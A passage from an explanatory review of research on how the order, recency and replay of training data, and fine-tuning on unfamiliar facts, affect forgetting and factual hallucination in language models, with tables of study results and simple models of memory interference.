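With 128,000 people, the best warm-up settings used a large subset for a long time, so the model might have done well simply because it had fewer people to learn. To test this, the researchers trained a model on only 83,000 people throughout. It got 97.7% of their attributes right, equivalent to about 63% of the attributes of all 128,000. The model with the warm-up reached 94.9% on the full population, so the warm-up did help it learn more people.

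The warm-up changes frequency as well as order. In one of the shorter runs, with 64,000 people and 8,000 steps, the model spent 1,500 steps on a subset of 8,000 people. Members of the subset would get about 37 exposures each and everyone else about 13, compared with 16 for everyone in ordinary training. The most useful comparison for isolating the effect of order is with the paper's scheme in which a group of "celebrities" appears more often throughout training. The warm-up also did better than that scheme, but the researchers chose the best settings for each separately and did not match the exposures, so the difference can't be attributed cleanly to order.

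More importantly, they tested the schedule only on knowledge. The paper's appendix compares the schemes by loss and accuracy on people in the training population, and gives no results for people outside it under the warm-up. It does remark that the signs of hallucination hardly changed when the population grew progressively. Since a warm-up also grows the population, this gives no reason to expect that a warm-up would reduce hallucination. A warm-up could even make hallucination start sooner, if it shortens the plateau and confident errors begin when the plateau ends. However, a model that knows more people would have fewer unknown people to make errors about.

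### What happens when new people arrive late

Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on 64,000 people on between 1,000 and 16,000 new ones. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it learned very little about the new ones. The model needed much more training to learn about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more of them.

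They attribute part of the problem to hallucination itself. When fine-tuning starts, the model makes confident but wrong predictions about the new people, and correcting this overconfidence takes many training steps. These steps also damage the facts it had already learned about other people.

In tests with 4,000 new people, replay reduced the final damage and helped the model recover lost facts, but did not prevent the initial drop. The original people made up between about a third and 97% of the fine-tuning examples. Wang and colleagues' mathematical analysis of a one-layer model is more favourable to replay. They found that penalties for changing the weights affect only how fast the model forgets, whereas replay changes the state in which training settles. The two results are compatible if replay improves the final state more than the early stages of training.

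Fine-tuning on people already in the pretraining data did not cause a collapse. In a population of 128,000 that included 8,000 celebrities, the model had learned about 50% of the other 120,000 people's attributes after pretraining. Further training on those people alone raised this to nearly 70%. This suggests that the damage comes from the people being new and not simply from training on a narrower dataset.

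To find where the damage occurs, the researchers first looked at the model's attention patterns, which changed very little during fine-tuning. They then built a toy network with no attention, only one feed-forward layer of 256 units, and trained it to link 8,192 random codes to 30 possible values. Training on new pairs made it lose the old ones in much the same way, and replay again helped only partly. This suggests that the feed-forward memories are the main cause, although *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes an explanation based on attention. The toy network shows that such a collapse can happen without attention, but not that attention plays no part in a language model.

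It is also unclear how much the model has really forgotten. Its loss on the original people rose almost to the no-knowledge baseline, but it still got some of their attributes right. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that brief training on a few old examples, or a change of prompt, can sometimes restore knowledge that seemed lost. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), which also used synthetic biographies, coined the term "spurious forgetting" for such cases.

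Davidson and colleagues found a similar split in larger models, with 3 to 14 billion weights. After training on unrelated facts, the models' accuracy at stating previously learned facts collapsed. Their accuracy at recognising the right answer declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models, so at least some of the information survived.

In their clearest test of order, Zucchet and colleagues divided the 64,000 people into 4, 8 or 16 groups and trained the model on one group after another. Each person had the same expected number of exposures, so the groups differed only in when they appeared. New groups became easier to learn as training went on, probably because the recall circuit had improved, but the model forgot old groups faster than it learned new ones.

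The model did not always know the last group best. With eight groups, it knew more about the second-to-last group, because the learning rate had fallen so low by the end of training that the model could barely learn the last one. The researchers measured only how well the model knew each group, not how confident it was about strangers.

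## Does it matter how long ago a fact last appeared?

Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on one group of people at a time and never returned to earlier groups. In ordinary pretraining, most facts come back, some every few steps and others only after billions of tokens, so how much the model retains depends on how quickly the effect of one exposure fades and how soon the next one comes.

### What one exposure does

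Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, using two sizes of OLMo, with one and seven billion weights. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and resumed OLMo's pretraining with these passages in some batches. Each batch held 2,048 sequences, or about four million tokens, and each passage replaced part of one sequence. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart. Another forty appeared ten times in varying paraphrases, and the last forty appeared once. Ordinary pretraining then continued for 1,500 steps.

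At every step, the researchers recorded the log-probability that the model gave to the final words of test sentences. Some sentences came straight from a passage, some paraphrased it, and some could be completed only by combining several of its statements. The log-probability jumped after each exposure to the passage, peaked within about 50 steps, and then fell until the next exposure. The model learned a fact by building up these small gains faster than it lost them.

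The larger model gained more from each exposure, but a model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion.

Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed down. Chang and colleagues call it a power law, but what they fitted is a straight line against the logarithm of time:

share of the gain left ≈ constant − a × log₁₀(steps since the peak)

When the larger model at 500 billion tokens was tested on sentences from the passages, a was 0.25 for passages repeated word for word and 0.21 for paraphrased ones, so each tenfold increase in elapsed steps removed 25 and 21 percentage points of the gain, respectively. Identical copies gave a bigger boost at first but were forgotten faster, so both kinds of passage ended at a similar level. The difference in forgetting rate was modest, and it disappeared or reversed in some tests of the model at 1.5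 trillion tokens.

Models forgot faster when trained with smaller batches. Reducing the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 raised *a* from 0.25 to 0.31 for identical copies. Each exposure also had a larger immediate effect, presumably because one sequence makes up more of a small batch. The unrelated text that follows would also have a larger effect for the same reason.

### Why a fact has to come back in time

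If the fitted line continues downwards, it eventually reaches zero, where the gain is completely lost. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which a model can't learn a fact, however long training lasts, because it loses each gain before the next exposure.

A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose that each exposure adds 1 to the strength of a fact, and that the strength halves every 1,000 steps. If the fact recurs every T steps, its strength just after an exposure tends to

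1 / (1 − 2^(−T/1000))

| Fact recurs every | Strength just before an exposure | Strength just after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 13.9 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 2 |
| 4,000 steps | 0.07 | 1.07 |

If the model needs a strength of 1.5 to give the right answer, it can learn a fact that recurs every 1,000 steps but never one that recurs every 4,000. More training doesn't help, because the less frequent fact's strength levels off below 1.5.

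The same illustration can show the effect of order when frequency is fixed. Suppose a fact has ten exposures in a run of 10,000 steps. Its final strength is about 2 if the exposures come every 1,000 steps, with the last at the very end. It is about 0.01 if all ten fall in the first 1,000 steps, and about 7.5 if all ten fall in the last 1,000. Shuffling makes such clustering unlikely. It also links recency to frequency, since a fact that makes up a smaller share of shuffled data usually has longer gaps between exposures.

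The evidence that forgetting has a sharp threshold is weak. For identical passages at 500 billion tokens, Chang and colleagues' extrapolated line reaches zero after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, but they measured forgetting for only about 1,500 steps. A true power law would never reach zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of an OLMo model's first epoch after another 2.3 trillion tokens, which suggests that a faint trace lasts much longer than the line implies, though it may be far too faint to produce a correct answer.

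Using smaller batches lowers the threshold much less when the threshold is counted in steps rather than tokens. With small batches, the line reaches zero after about 2.8 billion tokens, 37 times sooner than with large batches. But each small batch contains a sixteenth as many tokens, so the threshold in steps falls only from about 25,000 to about 11,000.

Later work supports the general idea that a fact must recur often enough. Gu and colleagues' small model could not learn biographies that made up too small a share of its training data, even when it was trained for much longer. This would happen if a fact had to recur within a certain interval to be learned, though Gu and colleagues attribute it to limited memory. The *Hubble* models remembered texts less well when they saw them only early in pretraining.

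Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, note that many of the earlier passages describe futuristic scenes such as interstellar travel. They wrote more realistic documents about invented events, such as news articles and blog posts, and mixed them with ordinary web text. Training on these varied documents improved answers to questions more than training on terse lists of the same facts. When invented text made up half or all of the training data, the models appeared to memorise its wording without a visible period of learning its content. These results strengthen the case for varied wording, but the experiment did not test how quickly models forget facts.

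None of this directly measures hallucination. Chang and colleagues looked only at probabilities and did not examine what the model would write.

### Pretraining in chronological order

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, tested the effect of recency at a much larger scale. They trained two models, each with six billion weights, on 2.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. They shuffled snapshots from 2020 to 2024 for one model and gave the other snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order, with about 315 billion tokens for each year. They saved a version of the chronological model at the end of each year's data, after a final stage of 30,000 steps with a falling learning rate.

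The researchers tested the models on KairosQA, a dataset they built from Wikidata, a database of facts with dates. It contains 7,167 subject–relation pairs, such as the Charlotte Hornets and their head coach, and the answer to each changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. About two fifths of the questions concern sports players' teams, and many others concern awards, public offices and coaches. The researchers kept only popular subjects, to reduce the chance that a wrong answer meant the fact was missing from the training data.

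Every question named a year. In the main test, the model usually had four candidate answers, drawn where possible from neighbouring years, so knowing who had coached the team at some point was not enough. In a second test, the model wrote the answer itself and was scored on how well its words matched the correct answer.

The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020. Its accuracy then dropped steeply and approached chance for 2024, even though its data included pages from that year. More training barely changed this pattern. The chronological model behaved differently, with each saved version doing best on the year just before its cutoff. The final version had these scores on the multiple-choice test, where chance is about 25%:

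| Year in the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1% |
| 2019 | 33.2% |
| 2020 | 32.4% |
| 2021 | 33.8% |
| 2022 | 35.2% |
| 2023 | 38.2% |
| 2024 | 38.6% |
| 2025 | 38.3% |

However, the chronological model showed a relative loss of older knowledge. This loss was milder when the model had to write the answers itself, probably because later versions had trained on more data overall. On general tests of language and knowledge, the chronological model lagged behind for much of training but caught up by the end.

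Fabre and colleagues suggest that the shuffled model favoured older facts because the web repeats them. A page from 2015 that is still online can appear in every later snapshot, whereas a fact from 2024 has had little time to spread. Several released models from other developers showed the same decline on recent years. Larger models in the same family did better overall but still showed the decline.

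Even at its best, the final model still chose the wrong candidate more than 60% of the time. Appearing late in training also did not make up for the fewer exposures of less popular subjects. When the model had to write answers about 2024, it scored about 0.4 out of 1 for the most popular tenth of subjects, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for the less popular half.

### How much of the difference comes from order?

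The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the two models trained on different years. The shuffled model had no snapshots from 2025, which would include many pages about events in 2024. The chronological version saved at the end of 2024 is a fairer match. It also did best on the year just before its cutoff, so the 2025 snapshots are unlikely to explain the whole advantage. But it also trained on pages from 2018 and 2019, which the shuffled model lacked.

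Fabre and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They had trained the shuffled model before the project began, and they argue that the 2018 and 2019 pages gave the chronological model no unfair advantage because those pages are of lower quality. The chronological model doesn't seem to have had a larger amount of recent data either. If the shuffled data were spread evenly across the years, it would contain about 500 billion tokens from each year, compared with 315 billion in the chronological run.

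The learning rate also complicates the result, because the chronological model trained on its newest pages while the rate was falling and little training remained to disturb what it learned. This timing is part of the effect of order, but shuffling most of the data and finishing with recent pages might give much of the same benefit as strict chronological order. The study did not test this, and it had only one full run for each order.

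Some of the advantage might also come from familiarity with recent writing. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained separate 411-million-parameter models, each on text from a single year. Loss increased with the gap between the training year and the test year, and it increased faster when the test text was newer. A model recently trained on 2024 pages may therefore assign higher probability to 2024 wording even when it hasn't learned the fact. The KairosQA candidates are all answers to the same question, which limits this problem but may not remove it.

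Most importantly for hallucination, Fabre and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence. Their scores don't show whether a shuffled model that is close to chance on 2024 questions spreads its probability evenly over the candidates or is sure of the wrong one. They also don't show whether the chronological model became more confident in its errors about older years.

### When is an outdated answer a hallucination?

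An outdated answer is a hallucination if the model gives it confidently and it is false for the date the question concerns. For example, "Boris Johnson" is the right answer if the question is who was British prime minister in 2020, but not if it is about 2023. A question without a date normally refers to the present, so a model that answers with a former prime minister's name and no qualification is wrong. The answer "In 2020 it was Boris Johnson" would be true, though not very helpful.

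If a fact changed after the training data ended, reordering the data could not supply the new answer. The model could avoid hallucinating only by expressing doubt or stating the date of its information. Order can matter when the training data contains both the old and new answers. The model may then fail because it never retained the newer answer, or because it retained both and is more likely to give the older one.

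Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to tell these two failures apart. They collected 8,746 changes in who held a post, such as head of government, chief executive or sports coach, and tested four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights. For each change, they compared the probabilities each model gave the old and new names, with and without a date in the question.

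Without a date, all four models preferred the old name in 53–54% of cases, which is so close to an even split that they may not have known either answer. Hossain and colleagues therefore set aside cases where a model gave the new name too low a probability even with a date. Among the rest, 4–10% were clear conflicts, in which the model preferred the old name without a date but the new one with it. These conflicts made up only about 2–13% of all the cases in which a model preferred the old name. The researchers warn that their rates are not estimates of how common such conflicts are in everyday use.

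For the clear conflicts, putting a phrase such as "In 2024" before the question shifted the models' preference to the new name 61–81% of the time. Asking for the current, most up-to-date fact did so only 15–42% of the time. The models had apparently associated the new name with its date but not with being current. Neither prompt reliably produced the new name when the models wrote freely, so these results reflect stored preferences more than the answers a user would get.

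A classifier trained on the models' activations could barely detect the conflicts. So Krasheninnikov and colleagues' probes, which could tell early training data from late, can't readily be used to spot outdated answers. Their models had learned the datasets in separate stages, but real training data mixes facts together.

### When the training data disagrees with itself

*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out that pretraining raises the probability of every answer in the data. No step determines which of two conflicting statements is right. If pages from 2020 name Boris Johnson as prime minister and pages from 2022 name Rishi Sunak, the model may give either name at random or give the more frequent one.

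When texts conflict because some contain mistakes, the true answer is often the most common one, because mistakes tend to differ. Suppose ten texts give a person's real birthday and ten others each give a different wrong date. The real date has half of the mentions, and each wrong date has a twentieth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) shows that this can mislead researchers who compare the true answer with one false answer at a time, because a model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its data will appear to be biased towards the truth.

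The paper avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the possible false answers. It reports on models of up to three billion weights, trained from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would assign half of the total probability to the right answer. Consistent errors are harder for a model to reject than scattered ones. In one test with the larger models, the right answer's share fell from about five percentage points above half to seven points below when the wrong answers followed a rule the models could learn.

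Outdated facts are among the most consistent kinds of error. Pages written during a prime minister's term all give the same name, and nothing in them shows that it is now outdated. A model also can't work out the new name from a rule, as it could with a maths answer.

The halving model illustrates how order could determine which of the two names ends up stronger. Suppose 16 texts name the old office-holder and two name the new one, in a run of 10,000 steps. If each name recurs at regular intervals, the old one has a strength of about 2.8 after each exposure and the new one about 1.0. If the old name instead appears every 500 steps until step 8,000, and the new name appears at steps 9,000 and 10,000, the run ends with the new name at 1.5 and the old one at 0.85. Chen and colleagues found a similar shift with conflicting maths answers, where fine-tuning on one version after the other made the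 model favour the later version much more often than shuffling did.

This benefit depends on the newer statement being the correct one. If a false rumour spreads late in the training data, the same effect would make the model more likely to repeat it. Chronological order can therefore reduce hallucinations based on outdated facts while increasing those based on recent falsehoods.

### Showing old data again

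Developers can try to preserve a model's old knowledge with replay, which brings earlier data back into later training. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this with 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with three billion weights on the oldest snapshot, then updated it on each later one in order. Their runs used 220 or 440 billion tokens in total. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, each on all the data up to a cutoff date, with the cutoffs roughly two years apart.

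The table gives results for the runs with 440 billion tokens. Each figure is the average loss per token minus that of a model trained on all the snapshots together, so lower is better.

| Training method | Earlier months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half new, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half new, half old, with a lower peak learning rate each month | −0.002 | 0.016 |
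| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Retraining from scratch | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Replay removed almost all of the forgetting, but too much replay made the model worse on current text. On text from earlier months, the half-and-half mixture with falling learning rates performed nearly as well as retraining and used 2.6 times less computation.

This result is more about training compute than about order, because the baseline model trained on only 220 billion tokens. When the continually updated model also trained on 220 billion tokens, its loss on earlier months was about 0.025 higher than the baseline with the half-and-half mixture and 0.072 higher without replay. Training month by month was therefore still slightly worse than having all the data from the start.

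The effect of replay varied by subject. It helped with mathematics questions and with the documentation of NumPy, an older programming library, but hurt on programming questions and on PyTorch, a newer library, where old pages took the place of more relevant recent ones.

Facts in Wikipedia also suffered less from the lack of replay than web text in general. Li and colleagues found that the model's loss on a month's Wikipedia facts was often lowest years after it had trained on that month's snapshot. This may be partly because later pages repeat old facts, so new data can provide its own replay. A fact that became true long ago can therefore have appeared in the training data recently. The study measured only loss on dated material such as this, because accuracy did not give a clear enough signal.

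Replay looked less promising for facts that change. Fabre and colleagues tried to restore older knowledge in the last 30,000 steps of their chronological run by training on an equal mixture of new pages from 2025 and educational pages from 2020. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test rose slightly for older years but fell for 2021 to 2025, and changing the proportions improved one period only by worsening the other. They also tried averaging the weights of versions from different years, but every average they reported did worse than the final model for every year from 2018 to 2025. The late replay used only one earlier year, so a broader mixture throughout training might have worked better. But when a fact has changed, replaying the old answer can also reinforce a response that is now wrong.

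Replay seems to work better when it covers more of the old facts. Wang and colleagues found that, with the same amount of replay, a model kept more of its old facts when it saw one biography of every person again than when it saw two biographies of half of them. In the halving model, too, a fact that never returns continues to fade, however often other facts come back.

The timing of replay may also matter. *FOREVER* (2026) compares schedules with the same total amount of replay and reports that gradually lengthening the gaps works better than equal or shrinking gaps. The halving model predicts the opposite, because shrinking gaps put more exposures near the end. So its fixed rate of forgetting is too simple, perhaps because repeated exposure makes a memory fade more slowly. *When to Review* (2026) proposes timing each example's replay separately, based on how well the language model currently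 predicts that example. On questions about Wikipedia and code, this recovered accuracy on old knowledge that was lost when training on new data alone.

Replay doesn't fully replace seeing material early, however. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares models that saw specialised data during their original pretraining with models that saw it only later, and the first group did better at every level of replay. Some lost answers also return without replay. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes old facts that became accessible again during further fine-tuning on new facts alone.

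When the original data is no longer available, a model can write its own replay material. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this eliminated forgetting in a tiny model that learned four tasks in turn, such as adding and sorting digits. Facts are harder to preserve this way. Wang and colleagues prompted the old model with the parts of each new text that received the most attention, then trained on its continuations together with the new text. In one test with synthetic biographies, the updated model reproduced about 30% of the old attributes exactly, compared with 3% when they chose the prompts at random. But a model may invent details when writing about people it half remembers, and further training would then expose it to those details. Wang and colleagues filtered out repetitive text but did not report how many of the generated statements were false.

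## Why does teaching new facts late cause false answers about old ones?

A language model has already learned most of its facts by the time it is fine-tuned. Developers use fine-tuning mainly to teach the model how to respond, but the example answers often contain facts it has never seen. As the model learns these new facts, it begins to give wrong answers to other questions that it used to answer correctly.

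In a controlled experiment reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied the share that it couldn't already answer correctly. The model learned these unfamiliar facts much more slowly than it fit the familiar ones. Its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly with the number of unfamiliar facts it learned.

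Gekhman and colleagues devised a test of what a model knows that later researchers have adopted. They ask the model each question many times, each time after a different set of example questions and answers. A fact counts as highly known if the model always answers correctly and unknown if it never does. Two categories in between cover facts the model recalls only some of the time.

Models learn unfamiliar facts slowly, so a simple remedy may be to stop training once the model has learned how to answer but before it has learned many of those facts. Developers can also remove the unfamiliar facts from the data or replace the answers about them with "I don't know".

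The model also gave more false answers to questions unrelated to the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that training had taught the model a general habit of giving answers its knowledge didn't support. Later studies have proposed disturbed attention and interference between memories as other causes.

Most of this research counts a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This measures accuracy rather than confidence, but the difference matters less here than in most studies because the models learn to reply with only a year or place name, which expresses no doubt.

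### Teaching a model about 3,000 invented people

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues controlled what a model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, on biographies of 2,000 of these people, leaving the other 1,000 unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the 2,000 and kept the other half for the final test.

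Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the baseline model only on questions about known people. For each of four other models, they switched the questions about one attribute to unknown people and left the questions about the other three unchanged. The table shows how well the models recalled that attribute for the test people, whose biographies were in every model's training data.

| Attribute | Fine-tuned on known people | Fine-tuned on unknown people |
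|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Subject of study | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by only about 1% on average, probably because the training data still included familiar examples of them. On real-world questions, which the fine-tuning data did not cover, accuracy fell by about 9% on average.

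Larger models were no better protected. The loss on the affected attribute was about 50% for a Llama model with one billion weights, 81% for a Qwen model with eight billion and 74% for one with 32 billion. However, the researchers trained the two largest models for only one epoch and at a lower learning rate. When they repeated the main experiment with real facts, the loss was about 37%.

The mix of facts mattered as well as the number of new ones. Dang and colleagues gradually replaced the known people in the questions about one attribute with new people. Accuracy fell slowly at first and steeply later when the remaining known people stayed in training. When those people were removed, accuracy fell almost in a straight line and was always lower for the same number of new facts. A small group of new facts can therefore do a lot of harm if training includes no familiar facts of the same kind.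 This is a problem for developers who try to filter out unfamiliar facts, because the few that slip through may form such a group.

Presenting the new facts as further pretraining didn't prevent the damage. In one such test the damage was mild: accuracy on birth years was 56.0%, compared with 65.5% for known people. When the researchers cut the batch size from 16 to one, which meant many more updates on the same data, those figures fell to 1.9% and 41.9%. Training on shorter pieces of text or on ten times as much data also made the damage severe. The researchers suspect that the damage depends on the number of updates.

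### Less attention to the name

Dang and colleagues traced the errors to a change in attention. As the share of unknown people in training rose, the model's attention to the person's name in a question fell, and so did its accuracy. Because attention weights add up to one, the lost weight moved to the words around the name. The researchers suggest that the model had partly associated the new answers with those words, so a phrase such as "when was … born" could trigger a wrong year for anyone.

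To test whether the change in attention causes the errors, researchers added a penalty to the training loss that grew as the outputs of the model's attention layers moved away from their values before fine-tuning. With this penalty, training on unknown people reduced accuracy much less, both on questions about the affected attribute and on real-world questions.

However, on real-world questions and on the other three attributes, attention to names fell further with the penalty than without it. To explain this, the researchers also applied the penalty to a model trained only on known people. That model ended with 3.67% lower accuracy and 9.21% less attention to names than the normal baseline. Training on familiar facts seems to strengthen attention to names, and the penalty blocks that useful change too.

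The test also can't fully separate attention from memory. An attention layer's output depends on the output of earlier layers, including the feed-forward layers that are thought to store facts. A penalty on attention outputs therefore also limits changes to stored facts.

### How errors spread to similar questions

If the model ties new answers to the words of a question, errors should spread to questions with similar words. Dang and colleagues tested this with questions that require a little reasoning, such as whether a person's birth year is an odd number. They trained the model on one kind of question about people new to it, then tested it on variants about people it had already learned about. One variant asked whether the year is even, which changes the meaning but hardly any words. Another kept the meaning but changed the wording, asking whether the year of birth, considered as an integer,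 belongs to the category of odd values.

| Test question compared with training question | Shared tokens | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Wording had a much larger effect than meaning. This may also explain why training on reasoning questions about unknown people hurt performance on simple factual questions more than on other kinds of reasoning question. The simple questions shared more of their words with the training examples.

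### The same examples with the familiar facts last

If training on familiar facts restores attention to names, it might help most at the end of training. Dang and colleagues built a fine-tuning set of mostly unknown people, with known people making up 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples. They trained one model on the examples in shuffled order and another with the known people last, a method they call KnownPatch.

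When 20% of the people were known, putting them last brought accuracy on the invented test people close to that of a model trained entirely on known people, and accuracy on real-world questions slightly above it. When only 5% were known, the model that saw them last still did substantially better on both tests than the one trained on shuffled data. Attention to names was also higher. The researchers report similar results with real facts and in models with one, eight and 32 billion weights.

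This is one of the most direct tests of whether order affects false answers, because the two models saw the same mixture of examples. The last examples could not have helped by reteaching the model the test people's birth years, because those people did not appear in fine-tuning. Those facts must have survived the training on unknown people, though the model could no longer use them well. Even when the researchers left one attribute out of the known examples, ending training with the other three greatly reduced errors about the missing one.

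The comparison is limited to accuracy on facts that the model already knew. A developer who is adding new facts also needs the model to remember them, and training on other material last could make it forget some of them. Dang and colleagues point out that invented biographies are simpler than natural text, and they did not test models with more than 32 billion weights. The shuffled model also had few familiar facts to learn from, so the advantage of putting them last might be smaller in a more balanced mixture.

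### Damage in a balanced mixture

Including familiar facts in the training data does not by itself prevent the damage. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on 8,000 highly known facts mixed with 8,000 unknown ones. The facts were of four kinds, such as which country a place is in. They then tested the model on other highly known facts of the same kinds.

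Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once the model had learned them. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. In two models with seven and eight billion weights, accuracy fell to about 85–86%, compared with 95–97% when they trained only on known facts.

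Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less securely, dropping from about 64% to 43% for those it had recalled in only some of the initial tests. The pattern reversed for facts it could barely recall. Training only on highly known facts cut accuracy on these from roughly 16% to 4 or 5%, whereas training on the full mixture left it at about 14%. Filtering out unfamiliar facts may therefore weaken the model's faintest knowledge, though the model was seldom right about these facts to begin with.

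### Which old facts are at risk

Kaplan and colleagues compared three possible causes:

- **Habit:** the model learns to answer whether or not it knows.
- **Capacity:** new facts use up limited memory and push out old ones.
- **Interference:** new facts disturb old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

To tell them apart, they taught the model invented places, each paired with a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question format, number of facts and training were the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

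Training on a million facts about places with name-like labels reduced accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, compared with no more than four when the labels were identifiers. Lack of capacity was probably not the main cause, because the model had to store the same number of facts in both cases. Replacing the real countries used as answers with invented names or identifiers hardly changed the result, so the drop in accuracy depended on the names of the places rather than the answers.

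The researchers also made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's activations for each set were to those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts from each set.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
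|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more a new name resembled real ones inside the model, the more damage it did.

### A simple model of interference

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified memory. Each subject has a key, k, a list of numbers that represents its name, and each answer has a direction, u. The memory is the matrix you get by adding up the products of u and k for all stored facts. To answer a question about a subject, the model multiplies the matrix by the subject's key and chooses the answer whose direction best fits the result.

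Suppose that one training step teaches the model answer a for a new subject. With learning rate η, the step adds

η(u_a − ū) k_newᵀ

to the matrix, where ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The score of any answer y for an old subject then changes by

η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × [k_new · k_old]

The first bracket determines which answers' scores rise or fall. The second measures how much the two subjects' keys overlap, which determines how strongly the change affects the old subject. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two keys are similar. If many such changes lift "Greece" above "Italy", the model will place Milan in Greece, even though the original link between Milan and Italy is still part of the sum.

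When the model learns many new facts, these disturbances partly cancel. The typical size of their total grows with the square root of S, which is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old subject. The model is likely to lose an old fact when the total disturbance exceeds the right answer's lead over its nearest rival. This would explain why facts the model knew less securely suffered more, since their right answers had smaller leads.

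The formula ranks the four sets of names correctly, but putting the measured similarities into it can give wrong predictions. For 10,000 name-like places with a similarity of 0.71, S is about 5,000. For a million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45, it is about 200,000, so the identifiers should have done far more damage, but they did less than half as much. The similarity scores may include features that the model's activations share for almost any input, which would exaggerate how much the identifiers overlap with real places. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it explains why overlap matters better than it predicts how much a model will forget.

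### Remedies in fine-tuning

Kaplan and colleagues used the balanced mixture to test several ways to protect old facts. The table shows the share of new facts that the model learned and the share of held-out old facts that it still got right at the end.

| Method | New facts | Old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Train only feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Train only attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
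| Shrink all weights towards zero | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Keep weights near a saved copy | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Protect the weights that matter most for known facts | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Train small added matrices (LoRA) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. It still learned the question format, so this method could suit a developer who wants to change only how a model responds. But in the larger models, training all the attention layers did not prevent forgetting, so the researchers had to restrict training to a single part of the attention mechanism.

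Self-distillation was the only method that let the model learn the new facts and keep most of the old ones. The researchers first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full mixture, with a penalty whenever its output probabilities drifted from the copy's. Training on the known facts first probably explains little of the benefit, because a penalty that kept the weights near a saved copy gave results close to ordinary fine-tuning.

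The penalty worked just as well when it covered only the 76 tokens to which the copy assigned the highest probability at each point. It had no effect when applied to 76 random tokens. This fits the interference account, since the most likely tokens include plausible wrong answers, such as "Greece" for a question about an Italian city.

A milder form of the problem appeared with more realistic data. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight model on 15,000 examples of instructions and responses, in which facts appeared only incidentally. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts peaked at 86.9% and ended at 79.5%. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. An AI judge rated responses from the self-distilled model about as highly as those from ordinary fine-tuning, and rated responses from attention-only training somewhat lower. The factual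 test had only 229 questions, so differences of a point or so mean little.

### When a new word turns up in unrelated answers

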